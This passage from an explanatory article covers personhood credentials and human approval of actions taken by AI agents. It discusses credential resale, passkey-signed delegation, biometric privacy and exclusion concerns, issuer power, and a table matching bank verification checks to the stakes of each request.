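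Regular renewal makes credentials harder to sell. If holders have to show their face to the issuer every 30 days, a credential sold at a random moment works for another 15 days on average, unless the buyer pays the seller to renew it. If a service checks the face at each use, as on Zoom, the seller has to be available every time. DiResta nevertheless expects people to rent out access for short periods, as they already do with bank accounts. The World Foundation concedes that people can steal, transfer or share credentials, and recommends checking again that the user is the original holder before risky steps such as account recovery.

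Even then, the check covers only the moment it takes place. Ana could look into the camera, get her badge and let software speak for the rest of the meeting. The credential shows that a person enrolled and, if the service checks again, that this person is nearby, but it gives no evidence about who or what is producing the voice.

### Recording whether a person approved

An honest agent could at least record when the person it acts for was present. In Ganesan's design, which nobody has fully built, Ana uses her passkey to sign a kind of delegation credential that lets the agent carry out routine actions. For a risky action, her phone shows a summary of exactly that action, and she has to approve it with her passkey. Each signed request has separate markers for whether the agent is within its permissions and whether a human has approved this particular action, so the company receiving it can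 tell a permission Ana gave last week from an approval she gave a few seconds ago.

Ganesan's design is for programming agents and assumes that nobody has taken over the operating system. It also can't help if Ana knowingly approves something harmful. There is no standard for such records yet. *Verified Human Root Attestation for Agent Delegation Chains and Audit Records* (Zagarella, 2026) is an individual proposal to the internet's standards body. In it, Zagarella observes that a chain of agents today leads back to a key or an account, with no standard way to show that a live, identified person started it. The FIDO Alliance (2026), which promotes passkeys, set up a working group on agents in April. According to its *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions*, one aim is for agents to sign in for their users without ever holding the users' credentials.

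### Privacy, exclusion and the power of issuers

Critics of personhood credentials object most strongly to biometrics. Privacy Guides' *Sam Altman Wants Your Eyeball* (2025) points out that people can change a leaked password but not their irises. The Conversation adds that users have to trust the company to delete or protect their data. World replies that the images stay under the user's control and that its software is open to inspection. The zero-knowledge proofs that hide Ana's later activity don't settle this dispute, which is about what the orb does with her images during enrollment.

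World has given cryptocurrency to people who enroll, and Brazil's data protection authority decided that such payments may interfere with free consent, according to EPIC's *Paying for Iris Scans*. Someone who needs the money is poorly placed to weigh a risk that may appear years later.

Any single method of enrollment will exclude some people. DiResta notes that manual work can wear down fingerprints, and that failures of Aadhaar, India's biometric identity system, have reportedly kept people from getting food rations. Adler and colleagues reply that personhood credentials don't have to use biometrics, and that people should be able to choose among issuers that accept different evidence, such as government documents or vouching by acquaintances. Offering this choice would reduce exclusion, but each additional issuer gives a dishonest user another chance to enroll.

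The hardest objection to answer is that issuers could gain too much power. Cryptography can prevent an issuer from seeing where Ana uses her credential, but not from refusing to give her one. DiResta compares this with the US Social Security number, which began in 1936 as a way to record pension contributions. The card was marked as not for identification, yet tax offices, banks and private companies gradually began to require the number. A few large issuers of personhood credentials could gain similar control over access to work or payments.

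Some critics also distrust the people selling these systems. In Citation Needed's *Worldcoin*, Molly White objects that the man selling protection from AI bots is also making the AI. Several of the 2024 proposal's main authors worked for OpenAI or Microsoft, so the criticism applies to that proposal as well as to World.

The proponents' best reply is that the alternative may be worse. Adler and colleagues fear that websites overwhelmed by fake users will demand legal identification from everybody, which could link each person's name to a complete record of their activity. This argument is persuasive for forums and comment sections, which don't need users' names, but much weaker for banks, which already have them. In a survey by DiResta and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, over three-quarters of the participants were willing to use such a credential for finance or health care,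 while roughly one in four would do so on social media. People are therefore least willing to use credentials where proving personhood without giving a name would be most useful.

### Which check fits which request

The right check depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose one request in 1,000 is fraudulent, and a callback costs the bank $4 and stops 80% of the frauds. The callback saves an average of 0.08% of the amount at stake, so it pays for itself on requests above $5,000. A passkey approval that stops the same share for one cent pays for itself above $12.50. A bank can therefore ask for approval in its app far more often than it can call customers, though this calculation leaves out the customer's time and distress.

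Changing a phone number is among the riskiest requests, even though it moves no money, because it can send later callbacks and codes to a criminal. The last column matters because some customers can't use the usual check, and a bank without an alternative shuts them out.

| Stakes | Example | What the service needs to know | Check that fits | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Asking about opening hours | Nothing about the caller | None | Not needed |
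| Low, but open to mass abuse | Buying tickets or opening a free account | That one person isn't using thousands of identities | Personhood credential, which an agent may carry | Identity document, or a limit on how often unverified users can try |
| Medium | Disputing one charge or paying the usual bill | That Ana allows this action | Delegation credential, or confirmation in the bank's app | One-time code from a paper card |
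| High | Large transfer or new payee | That Ana is present and approves this amount and payee | Passkey approval with a fingerprint, on a device her agent can't control | Callback plus a paper code, with a delay before the money leaves |
| High, because other checks depend on it | New phone number or replacement for a lost passkey | That this is the person who opened the account | An existing passkey plus a warning to the old number, or a visit to a branch | Home visit, or a person the bank has already verified who vouches for Ana |
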